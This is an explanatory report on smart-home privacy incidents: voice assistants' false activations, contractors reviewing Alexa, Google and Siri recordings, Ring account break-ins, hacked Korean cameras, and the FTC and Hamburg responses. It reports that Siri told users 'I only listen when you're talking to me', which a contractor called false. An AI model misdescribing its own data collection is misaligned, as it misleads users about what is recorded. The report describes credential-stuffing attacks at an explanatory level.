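# How smart-home privacy incidents changed consumer trust in home assistants and their regulation

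## How home assistants and cameras collect and store what happens at home

A home assistant is software that answers requests and controls devices in a home. The best known are Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri, and Google Assistant with its successor, Gemini for Home. Many people talk to them through a smart speaker, a loudspeaker with built-in microphones. Home cameras and video doorbells, such as Amazon's Ring and Google's Nest, record movement in or around a house and send the video to the owner's phone. Most of these products depend on the cloud, meaning servers that the company runs elsewhere, and records of what happens at home are often stored there.

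Since 2018 the public has learned that contractors listened to voice recordings, employees and strangers watched video from home cameras, and companies kept data that customers had asked them to delete. Each kind of incident happened at a particular point on the route a recording takes out of the home.

### From a spoken request to a stored recording

A smart speaker's microphones are normally on all the time, but the speaker should send nothing until somebody says the wake word, a phrase such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google". A small program on the device checks for it. In the version Apple has described, the microphone feeds a short loop of memory, and a low-power neural network scores each slice of sound against 23 possibilities: three states for each of seven speech sounds in the trigger phrases, plus silence and background noise. A second program combines the scores of successive slices. If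 the result is too low, the device discards the audio. Otherwise, a larger model checks the same snippet again, and on a personal device such as a phone, another model compares the voice with the owner's. A final check, which can overrule the earlier ones, uses the whole utterance, including anything after the wake word, to distinguish a request to the device, such as "What time is it?", from ordinary conversation, such as "Let's go grab lunch".

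The first detector has to run constantly on very little power, so Apple tunes it to miss few real requests and leaves the later stages to filter out mistakes. A stricter detector would miss too many of the owner's requests. Some mistakes still get through, and the device records conversations that nobody meant to share. These recordings, which start though nobody said the wake word, are called false activations. How often they happen depends on the device and on the talk or television in the room.

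Sound stays inside the home until an Amazon Echo speaker's own detector fires. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, the speaker then immediately starts streaming audio to the cloud, where more powerful computers check again for the wake word. If they do not find it, Alexa stops processing the audio and ends the stream. This second check shortens a false activation but cannot prevent one, because some of the conversation has already left the home.

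A light on the device shows when it is sending audio. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the audio includes a fraction of a second from before the wake word, and the stream ends when Alexa's software determines that the exchange is over. Newer assistants rely less on the wake word. When a customer joins Alexa+, the latest version of Alexa, Amazon turns on "Follow Up Mode," which accepts further requests without it. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a request.

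Software in the cloud transcribes the recording, works out what the speaker wanted and carries out the request. If the request involves a "skill", an add-on from another company, that company may receive the text but not the recording. The owner, or anyone else who can sign in to the account, can later play back the audio and read the transcript in the Alexa app.

How long companies keep this data depends on settings that many owners never open. When US regulators brought their case against Amazon in 2023, The Spokesman-Review reported that the company kept recordings indefinitely by default. Owners can have recordings deleted after three or 18 months, or choose not to save them, in which case Amazon still keeps the transcripts for 30 days. Google keeps Gemini for Home activity for 18 months by default, according to its *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*. If the user turns this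 history off, Google keeps the activity for up to 24 hours, and it saves audio only if the user has turned on a separate setting.

After a customer deletes a recording, Amazon may still keep records of the actions Alexa took, copies it no longer links to the customer, and systems it has already trained on the data.

Human reviewers listen to some recordings. Amazon says that people review "an extremely small sample" of interactions to check whether Alexa understood them, for example whether it mistook a question about the weather in Austin for one about Boston. Even a tiny share of a very large number of requests can require many reviewers. Google also uses reviewers, some of whom work for outside service providers, but says that they receive audio or video only from users who have separately agreed.

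### From movement at the door to a clip in the app

Cameras have no wake word and usually start recording when they detect movement. Consumer Reports found that most of the cameras it tested offer only this kind of recording, while others can record around the clock. Google's *Learn how Nest cameras store recorded video* describes one plan under which the camera saves a clip when it detects important motion or sound, and another under which it saves everything while it has power and a connection. The camera sends the video to the cloud over the home's Wi-Fi. If the connection fails, several Nest models store up to an hour of events in internal memory, which the owner cannot open, and upload them later.

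Software then checks the footage for people, sounds and activity, and sends an alert to the owner's phone. In some regions, the owner can also turn on face recognition so that the alert names familiar visitors. Ring's similar feature, Familiar Faces, keeps face data in the cloud. The Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* identifies this as its biggest concern about the product.

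Video storage usually depends on the owner's subscription. Ring offers live video and alerts without a subscription, but no recordings. In the US, it keeps subscribers' recordings for 30 or 60 days by default, depending on the model, and owners can choose any period from one to 180 days, according to Ring's *Adjusting your video storage time*. If an owner shares a clip through a link, the clip may remain available there after the owner deletes the original.

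The owner of a home camera is usually not the only person who can view its recordings. Ring lets an owner add "Shared Users", who can watch recordings but cannot delete them or change the camera's settings. Google warns owners to invite only people they trust, because members of a Google home get broad rights over its devices. Household members whose voices the system recognises can also search the video history on a smart display, if the subscription allows it.

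Video from a home camera can sometimes be recovered even if the owner doesn't pay to store it, as a case in February 2026 showed. Nancy Guthrie, the mother of the US television host Savannah Guthrie, disappeared from her home in Tucson, Arizona, and somebody had removed her Nest doorbell camera. The sheriff said at first that there was no footage because Guthrie had no paid subscription and other data had overwritten the video. Days later the FBI released pictures of a masked person at her door, which its director said had come from "residual data located in backend systems". Tom's Guide (2026) noted that this model keeps about three hours of event video even without a subscription. In Michigan Public's *How the FBI might have gotten inaccessible camera footage* (2026), the forensics specialist Jim Jones of George Mason University suggested that the camera probably sent its video to the cloud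 anyway. Google then had no obligation to keep it, he said, but data can stay in storage for some time before anything overwrites it. The FBI gave no details, so his explanation remains an informed guess.

### Employees, police and intruders

Companies set their own rules for which workers can open the recordings on their servers, and those rules were once very loose. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, said about 30,000 Amazon workers had access to Alexa recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *Thirty Thousand Amazon Workers Could Access Alexa Data, FTC Says* (2023). The figure doesn't show how many of them listened. Amazon disputed the agency's claims and denied breaking the law. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) alleged that every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in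 Ukraine could watch and download any customer's video until Ring began to narrow access in September 2017. Ring now says its staff can view only the videos that customers have posted publicly.

Police can seek a clip from the owner or from the company. Ring says it hands over video only in response to a valid search warrant. A subpoena, which is easier to obtain, yields at most account details such as a name, an address and billing information. Ring normally tells the owner before it complies.

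An emergency exception in US law lets a company give customers' communications to police without a warrant or consent if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury (Vantine, 2022). Ring told Senator Ed Markey that it had done so 11 times in the first part of 2022, and *Ring Gives Videos to Police without a Warrant or User Consent*, by the security specialist Schneier, publicized the figure. The digital-rights group EFF (2024) objects to leaving the decision to Ring or the police because it doubts that either can reliably tell what counts as an emergency.

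An intruder needs only the account's password, which has often already leaked. In credential stuffing, attackers take passwords stolen from one service and try them on accounts at another, which works whenever a customer has reused a password. The FTC alleged that intruders with a Ring password could watch live and stored video, speak through the camera, set off alarms and change settings. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, blocks most of these intrusions. End-to-end encryption, in which only the customer's devices hold the keys, keeps the company and its staff from viewing the content.

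### Why companies wanted the recordings

Amazon, Google and Ring had a technical reason to keep recordings that had already served their purpose, because speech and image software learns from labelled examples. To label them, a person listens to a clip and writes down the words, or watches a video and marks which shape is a person and which is a car. *Multi-Task Learning for Voice Trigger Detection*, a paper by Apple researchers, describes training a general speech model on a large labelled dataset and then refining it on a much smaller set of wake-word examples, which are hard to collect.

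Recordings from real homes are better than studio recordings for training speech recognition software because they contain the accents, background noise and half-finished sentences that the software has to handle. Children's speech was particularly useful because it differs from adults' speech. The FTC argued that the children's recordings Amazon had unlawfully kept gave the company a valuable database for training Alexa to understand children.

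Accidental recordings, which customers least expected to exist, were also among the most useful to engineers. A detector needs examples of sounds that resemble its wake word to learn to ignore them, and Google says that it uses transcripts of accidental activations to make such activations less common.

### People who never agreed to anything

Companies generally justify these practices by pointing to terms that the customer accepted, but bystanders never accepted those terms. Bystanders are people recorded by a device that someone else set up, including guests, children, neighbours and delivery workers. The person who installs Gemini for Home acknowledges Google's disclosures on behalf of "all current and future devices and users in the home", and Google suggests discussing the disclosures with children and guests.

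Google treats voices it cannot identify differently from those it recognizes. It says it does not train its AI models on the audio or transcripts of unidentified guests, though it stores the transcripts temporarily to deal with technical faults. Guests have no history page, so they have no obvious way to see or delete what the speaker picked up. For cameras, Google leaves much of the responsibility to the owner, who may need to put up a notice or, depending on local law, get visitors' consent before scanning their faces. Owners are unlikely to ask for consent from a courier who is at the door for only a few seconds.

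### The legal tools

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so regulators and customers have relied on several narrower ones. The broadest is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if a company misstates or omits a material fact. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Companies often settle these cases by accepting a consent order, usually without admitting the charges.

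The rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers online services directed to children under 13. Companies that run these services must notify parents, obtain their consent and delete a child's data when a parent asks. They may not keep the data longer than reasonably necessary.

Wiretap laws forbid intercepting or recording private conversations without consent. Federal law generally requires the consent of one participant, while California and some other states require everyone's. These laws are hard to apply to false activations, because nobody in the room chose to start a recording.

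Biometric consent laws cover voiceprints and faceprints, the measurements that let software recognise a person. The best known, a 2008 Illinois statute, requires companies to get a person's written consent before collecting such data and lets individuals sue over violations.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It requires a legal basis, such as consent, for handling information about any identifiable person, and gives that person rights to see the data and have it erased. A visitor whose data is collected has the same rights as the customer.

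### Main incidents and responses, 2018–2026

- May 2018: The Seattle television station KIRO reported that an Echo had recorded a Portland family's conversation and sent it to one of their contacts.
- January 2019: After reports that Ring staff could watch customers' video, the company told Fortune (2019) that they annotated only public clips and those of consenting users.
- April 2019: Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people to listen to Alexa recordings, a story relayed in MacRumors' *Thousands of Amazon Employees Listen to Alexa Requests for Improvement Purposes* (2019).
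- July 2019: A contractor leaked more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, according to GMAL.
- August 2019: Apple suspended human review of Siri recordings after a report in The Guardian.
- September 2019: Google, which had paused human review, announced new privacy protections for it, as described in BetaNews' *Google to automatically delete more audio recorded by Assistant*.
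- December 2019: News outlets reported that hackers were using Ring cameras to threaten children and families.
- July 2022: Ring disclosed its 11 emergency handovers of video to police.
- May 2023: Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over Alexa recordings and location data, and Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million over access to its cameras.
- June 2023: A federal court entered the FTC (2023) order against Ring.
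- January 2024: Ring stopped handling police requests to users for footage through its Neighbors app.
- April 2024: The FTC began sending Ring customers refunds of more than $5.6 million.
- January 2025: Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a class action over Siri recordings.
- March 2025: Amazon withdrew a setting that had let some Echo owners keep their voice recordings out of the cloud.
- February 2026: The FBI released the recovered video from Nancy Guthrie's Nest doorbell.

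## How contractors came to hear recordings from voice assistants

In 2019 journalists revealed that people were listening to recordings from Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri. The companies called this work annotation, transcription or grading. Most of what the public knows about it comes from reviewers who talked to reporters. Amazon's reviewers did so despite having signed nondisclosure agreements.

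### From a stored clip to a labelled example

Reviewers heard only a sample of recordings, since there were too many to check them all. Google said it picked snippets at random, according to PCWorld. But contractors said in *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*, an investigation by the Flemish public broadcaster VRT NWS in Belgium, that reviewers were sent commands the software struggled to interpret. Both accounts may be true of different batches. The selection method affects any estimate of how often reviewers heard accidental recordings, because assistants often fail to interpret snatches of background conversation, such as talk at dinner.

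Google and Apple then took the customer's name off the clip. Google replaced it with a serial number. Apple used a random identifier, which it removed after six months, and it could keep the audio for longer. Amazon removed less, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019), whose reporters saw a screenshot of a reviewer's display with the customer's first name, an account number and the device's serial number.

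Two workers in Amazon's Bucharest office said that each person reviewed as many as 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift, or about one every half-minute. An Amazon worker in Boston searched stored recordings for the words "Taylor Swift" and marked that the customer meant the singer. At Google's subcontractors, reviewers corrected draft transcripts produced by speech recognition software, noted whether the speaker was a man, a woman or a child, and wrote out every cough and pause. Apple's contractors graded Siri on whether the customer had meant to activate it, whether it should have been able to help, and whether its answer was appropriate.

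Removing a name from a file does little to protect a speaker who says an address aloud. VRT's reporters heard addresses in the Google recordings clearly enough to find the people concerned and play them the clips. One man recognised his own voice, and a couple recognised their son and grandchild. Reviewers also often discovered who was speaking, because they had to spell every person, street and company correctly and looked up unfamiliar names on Google or Facebook.

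Amazon's own software made identification easier still. Later in April 2019, Bloomberg published a second story, which the Daily Herald ran as *Amazon's Alexa reviewers can access customers' home addresses*. Five employees said that some reviewers could see the latitude and longitude stored with a customer's device. In a demonstration, one of them pasted coordinates into Google Maps and got from a voice command to what looked like a picture of the customer's house in less than a minute. A smaller group of workers could type in a customer number and see home and work addresses, phone numbers and any contacts the customer had shared. Amazon gave reviewers this access for tasks such as checking the spelling of Laura's name against the contact list when somebody said "Send a message to Laura."

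Bloomberg found no sign that anyone had used these tools to track down a customer. But according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), about half of the 30,000 employees with access to Alexa recordings had no business need for it, and many of them did not work on Alexa products. The agency alleged that this violated Amazon's policy of giving employees only the access their jobs required.

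### An Echo sends a conversation to a contact

A year before these disclosures, a family in Portland, Oregon, learned that their Echo had recorded them by mistake. In May 2018, a woman who gave her name only as Danielle got a call from one of her husband's employees in Seattle. He told her to unplug her Alexa devices immediately because he had received audio files of what was going on in her house (Pullen, 2018, *Amazon Explains Why Woman’s Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded*).

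WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation* reported that Amazon attributed the incident to a series of misunderstandings. The Echo woke because a word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa." It then mistook other speech for a request to send a message and asked aloud who should receive it. It matched the talk that followed to a name in the couple's contacts and asked them to confirm it. Finally, it heard "right" in the conversation and sent the recording.

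If this account is correct, the software misheard the couple four times in a row and spoke twice in the room without anyone stopping it. Asking for confirmation is a safeguard only if people notice the question and the software, which might have misheard the request, reliably hears the answer.

In the Portland case, an acquaintance heard the recording, not a reviewer, and the family learned of it only because he phoned. KPBS (2018) reported that the couple had put devices in every room to control the temperature, lights and security, and that they unplugged them. Danielle said of the Echo, "I'm never plugging that device in again, because I can't trust it."

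### Three disclosures in four months

On April 10, 2019, Bloomberg reported that a team of thousands of employees and contractors listened to Alexa recordings in places including Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania. Its story drew on seven people who had worked on the program. Most of the recordings were dull, but reviewers also heard a woman singing off key in the shower, a child screaming for help and what two workers believed was a sexual assault. They used internal chat rooms to ask for help with unclear words and sometimes to share recordings that amused them. Amazon said it had procedures for distressing recordings. Two employees in Romania who had asked for guidance said they were told it was not Amazon's job to interfere.

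Amazon had told customers that it used their requests "to train our speech recognition and natural language understanding systems," but it did not explicitly say that people might listen to the recordings. Customers could opt out of having their recordings used to develop new features, but Amazon acknowledged that reviewers might still hear recordings from customers who had opted out.

Amazon responded that it annotated only a tiny sample of recordings, without giving a percentage, and that reviewers had no direct access to information that identified customers. After Bloomberg's second story, about the maps and addresses, Amazon instead stressed that few employees could use the tools and that it audited their access. By then, some reviewers had found that they could no longer open software they had previously used.

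VRT's investigation of Google Assistant followed in July. Its reporters had three sources and listened to more than 1,000 Dutch-language clips from Google Home speakers and the Assistant phone app. In 153 of them, nobody had said "Okay Google." Those 153 included bedroom conversations, parents talking to their children, arguments and business calls. The other clips included many medical questions. One source had transcribed a recording of a woman in evident distress and knew of no clear rule on what to do about it, although there were specific instructions for passwords and account numbers.

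Google disclosed in its terms that it recorded and stored what people told the Assistant, but not that anyone might listen to the recordings. In a video meant to calm fears of being overheard, the company's Dutch office had said, "No, you are not being eavesdropped." VRT conceded that this was narrowly true, since nobody at Google was listening live.

In reply, Google said that its language experts reviewed about 0.2% of audio clips and that it did not link those clips to personal information. According to PCWorld, Google also said it instructed reviewers not to transcribe background conversations, but VRT's sources described writing down everything they heard. Amazon's reviewers also had to transcribe accidental recordings. Google announced an investigation into the contractor who had leaked the clips, according to ITPro's *Google defends eavesdropping on smart speaker recordings*.

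Bloomberg had mentioned in April that people reviewed Siri's performance. At the end of July, The Guardian reported what those people heard. An Apple contractor described hearing conversations between doctors and patients, business deals, apparent drug deals and couples having sex. The most sensitive material came from accidental activations, which the contractor said were most frequent on the HomePod speaker and the Apple Watch. The watch could activate Siri when its owner raised a wrist and spoke, and some of its recordings were as long as 30 seconds. Staff could report an accidental activation as a technical fault but had no procedure for reporting what the recording contained.

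Apple had said that it used the data to help Siri "understand you better," but not that people listened to the recordings. It also offered customers less choice than its rivals did, because the only way to opt out was to turn Siri off. When asked whether it was always listening, Siri replied, "I only listen when you're talking to me," which the contractor called patently false. This was awkward for Apple, which had advertised the iPhone's privacy on a Las Vegas billboard that January.

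Apple responded that contractors graded less than 1% of daily activations, that most of these clips lasted a few seconds, and that it did not attach them to an Apple ID. The contractor said that location, contact details and app data came with the recordings. Both statements can be true, because a clip without an Apple ID can still come with enough information to find the person.

The evidence behind the three stories varies in strength. The Guardian relied mainly on one anonymous worker, while VRT could check its sources against a large collection of recordings. But all three companies confirmed that people listened to recordings, and none denied that its assistant sometimes recorded by mistake. Experiments were needed to determine how often this happened.

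### How often speakers recorded by mistake

Two research groups tested smart speakers for accidental activation by playing television to them. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, put 11 speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and fixed a sensor over each one's activity light. They played television series, news programmes and collections of recorded speech in 24-hour blocks, each block twice. Whenever a light came on, they replayed that moment ten times to see whether the speaker would activate again. Two people then checked that nobody had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander."

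In 12 days of English-language audio, the researchers found 99 false activations for "Alexa," 77 for "Computer," 57 for "Amazon" and 43 for "Echo," all wake words for Amazon speakers. Google's speaker had 16 and Apple's HomePod had eight. A Harman Kardon speaker running Microsoft's Cortana had 197. On average, the "Alexa" speaker made a repeatable mistake about once every three hours of audio, and the HomePod about once every 36. Most of the errors are easy to understand. "A lesson" set off Alexa, "OK, cool" set off Google's speaker and "a city" set off Siri.

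The team also took apart the software on an early Echo. Its detector gives each sound a score between 0 and 1 and wakes the device if the score exceeds 0.57. While the Echo is playing music or handling a call, a score of 0.43 is enough. Sounds that score between 0.1 and the threshold count as near misses, and the Echo does not upload them. If a second check on Amazon's servers rejects a sound that woke the device, the stream stops after a second or two. But for many wake words, the servers accepted about half of the false activations, and the device could then upload ten seconds or more. Microsoft's check was far better and accepted only eight of Cortana's 197 false activations.

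For *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of Netflix programmes, containing more than a million words, twice to seven smart speakers in Boston and twice to a similar set in London. They used cameras and network traffic to detect when a speaker woke. The highest rate for a single programme was 0.95 false activations an hour, from a Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*. Across all the programmes, the worst devices averaged 0.40 an hour. Most activations were short, but a tenth of the HomePod's lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to capture part of a private conversation. Unclear or foreign speech caused more false activations, which suggests that people who speak English with difficulty are at higher risk.

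The two studies' results for the HomePod differ sharply. Dubois and colleagues measured 0.38 false activations an hour, which would produce more than 100 in 12 days, while Schönherr and colleagues counted eight. This is probably partly because Schönherr's team counted only activations that recurred on replay. Most of those in the Dubois experiments were erratic, and the same line of dialogue would wake a speaker one time and not the next. The two teams also used different programmes and software versions.

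Neither set of figures gives the rate in an ordinary home, where people talk over each other and the television may be off. They also describe the devices of 2019 and 2020, and companies update this software often. In their experiments, Dubois and colleagues found no evidence for the popular fear that speakers recorded constantly. The data protection authority of the German city-state of Hamburg, known as HmbBfDI, had set up a laboratory to investigate complaints that phones were eavesdropping to choose advertisements. It had yet to confirm a single case of unauthorised microphone use, according to its annual report for 2019, *28. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2020).

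### Few clips per home, many in total

Google and Apple responded to the disclosures by saying that reviewers heard a small percentage of recordings, but even a small percentage can include several recordings a year from one home. Suppose a household activates its assistant 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year. If reviewers hear 0.2% of the clips, as Google said, they hear about 15 a year from this household. Roughly 15% of the clips in VRT's collection were accidental. At that rate, about two of the 15 would be conversations that nobody meant to record.

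Ten million such households would produce 200 million clips a day. Reviewers would hear 400,000 of them, including about 60,000 recorded by accident. At the pace of Amazon's Bucharest office, this would take at least 400 reviewers a day.

| Company | Share of clips it said people reviewed | Clips heard per home in a year | Clips heard per day from ten million homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 0.2% | About 15 | About 400,000 |
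| Apple | Less than 1% | Fewer than 73 | Fewer than 2 million |
| Amazon | "Extremely small," no figure given | Unknown | Unknown |

These numbers illustrate the scale and are not estimates of what happened. The 20 activations a day and the ten million homes are assumptions. The 15% is the weakest figure, because VRT's clips were a leaked batch in one language and not a random sample. If Google sent its reviewers the commands that were difficult for its software, accidental recordings would also be more common among the reviewed clips than among recordings in general. For a rough comparison, one person in the Alexa story said that reviewers each transcribed up to 100 accidental recordings a day, out of as many as 1,000 clips. Both figures are maximums, so dividing them does not give a reliable rate, but they suggest that accidental recordings were a routine part of the job.

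### The argument over human review

The companies needed listeners because speech software learns from examples that people have labelled. Gadgets 360 reported that Google said contractors helped it to understand language patterns and accents. Such help matters most outside standard English. A person who knows the language can hear at once when the software mistakes the French words *avec sa* ("with his" or "with her") for "Alexa," or when an Echo that answers to "Echo" wakes because a Spanish speaker said *hecho* ("fact").

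Human review can also benefit privacy, though the companies said little about this. Clips that reviewers have marked as accidental recordings help engineers make such recordings rarer. Schönherr and colleagues automated nearly everything else in their experiment but still needed two people to confirm each false activation.

The companies could have told customers that people reviewed their recordings. Instead, Amazon, Google and Apple all said that recordings improved the service, without mentioning that people listened to them. Florian Schaub, a University of Michigan professor who studies smart speakers and privacy, told Bloomberg that people had been conditioned to think of these devices as "just doing magic machine learning." A customer who had known about the listeners might have kept the speaker out of the bedroom, or unplugged it before calling a doctor. Reviewing only a small percentage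 of recordings made a customer less likely to be overheard, but it did not mean the customer had agreed to it. Even the Apple contractor asked the company only to tell users about Siri grading, not to stop it.

A company that relied on volunteers' recordings would need to recruit a broad range of people, because volunteers may not be typical users and software trained only on their speech could serve everyone else worse. While Google was giving its assistant's audio to subcontractors, it was already inviting the public to describe images and facial expressions through a free tool called Crowdsource. In its later guidance on the Alexa and Ring cases, the FTC asked whether consumers know when their data is under review.

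### Hamburg steps in

On August 1, 2019, within weeks of VRT's report, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Johannes Caspar, became the first regulator to act. He announced proceedings to bar Google's employees and contractors from listening to Assistant recordings for three months. He said there were "currently significant doubts" that Google Assistant complied with EU data protection law, according to CDRInfo's *Google to Stop Assistant Speech Data Transcription in EU* (2019). The Local's *Germany orders Google to stop listening in on audio recordings* (2019) reported that his concern extended beyond the devices' owners to everyone who came into contact with them, including household members and guests.

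Ireland would normally have handled this, because Google has its European headquarters there and the GDPR gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority in a company's home country. Caspar relied on Article 66, which lets another country's authority step in for up to three months if people's rights need urgent protection. This was apparently the first use of the power, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google ordered to halt human review of voice AI recordings*.

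Accounts differ on whether the Hamburg authority had to issue a formal order. Its annual report says that it prohibited the reviews and that Google complied. Google said it had told the authority on July 26 that it had already stopped them, and The Local described the company as pre-empting an order. Google promised not to transcribe recordings anywhere in the EU for at least three months from August 1.

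Hamburg also required Google, if it started again, to obtain users' active consent before storing their audio and to warn them that the Assistant might wake by mistake and record without their noticing. The consent requirement went further than VRT's objection to people listening to the recordings, because it applied to Google keeping the audio at all.

Caspar's office called for a similar check on Apple and Amazon. Apple announced the same day that it was suspending Siri grading worldwide while it reviewed the program, and that a future software update would let users choose whether to take part. The Guardian's story had appeared only the week before, Consumer Reports noted. Lasting changes to review settings came later.

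A three-month pause without a fine was a modest penalty, but it came quickly by the standards of European data protection. In the same annual report, Caspar complained that no authority had yet penalised a large global internet company in a cross-border case under the GDPR, which was then well into its second year. He blamed slow lead authorities and a cumbersome system of consultation between countries.

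Hamburg also offered to help write common European rules for voice assistants. Two years later, the board of the EU's national data authorities (EDPB, 2021) published guidelines advising companies against tying a voice assistant to the same account as email or video streaming, because the resulting privacy policies were too long and complex to meet the GDPR's transparency requirement.

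## How hackers, employees and software faults exposed home cameras

Voice recordings reached strangers mainly because companies sent them to reviewers, but private video got out in more ways. Intruders signed in with stolen or guessed passwords, and employees opened footage they had no reason to see. Faults in cloud software let customers see into each other's homes. Some companies also sent images outside the home after promising to keep them there, or without making clear who would look at them.

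Ring is the best-documented case, but most of the detail comes from allegations in a complaint that the FTC filed in May 2023. The FTC files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law or is about to. Ring settled, so no court tested the evidence. In the settlement, Ring neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record, but in a blog post the same day, Ring (2023) disagreed with them and denied violating the law.

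### Stolen and guessed passwords

Credential stuffing relies on passwords that customers have reused from other services. In a brute force attack, a program tries common passwords and variations on them. Most attempts of either kind fail, so the attacker needs to make a great many with little effort.

The FTC alleged that Ring made it easy for attackers to try stolen passwords on its accounts. In an internal document from 2019, Ring employees wrote that the company had permitted thousands of login requests a second from a single internet address, when half a dozen a day would have been appropriate. An attacker can try a million leaked passwords in about 17 minutes at 1,000 attempts a second, compared with more than 450 years at six a day. Such a limit makes attacks slower and more expensive, though it does not stop all of them, because attackers can spread their attempts over many addresses.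 The employees expected that slowed attackers would "definitely look elsewhere", and wrote that without such defences, "unwittingly, we aid and abet" the people who had stolen the passwords.

Ring suffered attacks in 2017 and 2018 and, according to the complaint, had other warnings too. Between September 2017 and April 2019, it received four reports through its reward scheme for security researchers that its logins did not limit password guesses. One researcher had guessed his own password after 1,000 tries without Ring noticing. Testers from an outside security firm criticised Ring's password rules, which allowed passwords as simple as "abcd1234". News reports in December 2018 and April 2019 described similar attacks on other companies' customers, including owners of Nest cameras.

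Ring began to offer two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, in May 2019, long after many of its competitors. Ring left it optional and, the FTC said, did little to encourage it. Fewer than 2% of customers turned it on that year. Ring also had some limits on repeated attempts to log in to one account, but none on attempts to log in to many accounts from the same internet address. The limits therefore didn't cover typical credential stuffing, in which a program may try each account only once or twice.

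According to the complaint, attackers got into the accounts of about 55,000 US customers between January 2019 and March 2020. In at least 910 of those accounts, with about 1,250 devices, the intruder went on to open a stored video, a live stream or the customer's profile. Intruders also had working passwords for the other accounts and could have watched, but the complaint doesn't say how many did. The FTC's press release was less precise, describing hackers accessing the videos, live streams and profiles of approximately 55,000 customers.

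The intruders seem to have preferred indoor cameras. About 500 of the 1,250 devices were indoor models, although these made up a fairly small part of Ring's range. In at least 20 cases the intruder kept access for more than a month.

Some intruders used the cameras' speakers to talk to the people they were watching. One taunted a child in the bedroom she shared with her siblings, and she became so afraid of the room that she needed therapy. Another threatened to harm a family unless they paid a ransom in Bitcoin. An 87-year-old woman in an assisted living facility heard sexual propositions and threats.

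Some intruders broke into cameras for entertainment. Customers who sued Ring described a podcast called NulledCast, which livestreamed break-ins. The *Lemay v Ring LLC complaint* (2020) alleges that in one episode a hacker played a siren through a Florida family's camera and then shouted racist comments at them. Vice also reported that its technology site, Motherboard, had uncovered the podcast, found hackers on crime forums discussing tools for breaking into Ring accounts, and bought a Ring camera to test its security.

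A much larger case in South Korea required even less skill. In early December 2025, police announced the arrest of four people over the hacking of 120,000 cameras, whose footage was used in sexually exploitative videos, according to The Star's *120,000 home cameras were hacked for sexual videos, South Korean police say* (2025). The cameras were in private homes, karaoke rooms, gyms and medical clinics. The suspects apparently worked separately. TechCentral.ie (2025) reported that one of them hacked 63,000 cameras and made 545 videos, and another hacked about 70,000 and made 648. Both sold their videos for virtual currency. Their totals add up to more than 120,000, probably because both men hacked some of the same cameras.

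Most of these cameras had passwords made of repeated characters or simple sequences, so the attackers did not need a list of leaked passwords. Financial News reported that police also arrested three people for buying or watching illegal recordings on the websites involved. Requiring owners to set a strong password before their cameras could connect would have prevented much of the hacking, and some countries now regulate the default passwords on devices.

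### Who is to blame for a reused password

When the Ring break-ins became news in December 2019, the company said it had found no sign of an intrusion into its own systems and that the attackers had taken the passwords from other services. The FTC's complaint is consistent with this, describing people who signed in with credentials they had guessed or obtained from breaches elsewhere.

Ring's position has a reasonable argument behind it, since a customer who uses one password for a bedroom camera and a shopping site is taking a risk they could avoid for free. The Korea Herald's *120,000 private cameras hacked, used to record sexual content* reported that South Korean police also advised camera owners to choose a more complicated password, change it at least every six months and update the camera's software often.

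The FTC answered that the attack was well known and that Ring could have prevented or reduced it with cheap, standard measures. A practice is legally unfair only if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the harm, so the FTC also had to address the customers' share of the blame. It argued that customers could not reasonably have avoided the harm because they had no way of knowing about Ring's failings.

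No customer could have known that Ring let one address try thousands of passwords a second, but customers could have known not to reuse a password, and from May 2019 they could have turned on two-factor authentication. Ring would therefore have a fair defence against part of the case if the only question were whether a careful person could have stayed safe.

The FTC has a stronger argument about who could have stopped the attacks. Ring could see thousands of failed logins coming from one place, while each customer could see only one account. The complaint lists measures that a company in this position can take, such as warning customers about a login from an unfamiliar device or two devices signed in at once, and comparing new passwords with lists of leaked ones. Ring later adopted some of these measures. It made two-step login compulsory in 2020, and by 2023 it was scanning for customers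 whose reused passwords had appeared online and warning them. Customers may be at fault for reusing passwords, but a company can make a stolen password useless, as Ring eventually did.

Ring also said that it had "promptly addressed" these matters before the FTC began its inquiry. It may well have acted before the inquiry, as many of the changes listed in the complaint date from 2018 to 2020, but "promptly" is harder to accept. Ring did not offer even optional two-factor authentication until May 2019, after attacks in two successive years. The complaint's count of compromised accounts stops in March 2020, so it does not show how well compulsory two-factor authentication worked.

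Neither side's argument has much to do with the people in the room, since the children who heard a stranger's voice had not chosen any password.

Camera owners may also be unable to judge what they are buying. Jo (2025), in *How IP cameras become South Korea's quiet privacy risk*, blamed the country's problem on cheap devices and loose rules as well as weak passwords. Later evidence supports this view. In *가정용 홈캠, 사생활 유출 취약점 확인* (roughly, "Home cameras found to have privacy flaws"), 홍연주 (November 2026) reported security flaws in ten home cameras on the South Korean market. Some of them let outsiders watch video from inside the home without permission, which can expose even careful owners.

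### Employees who watched customers

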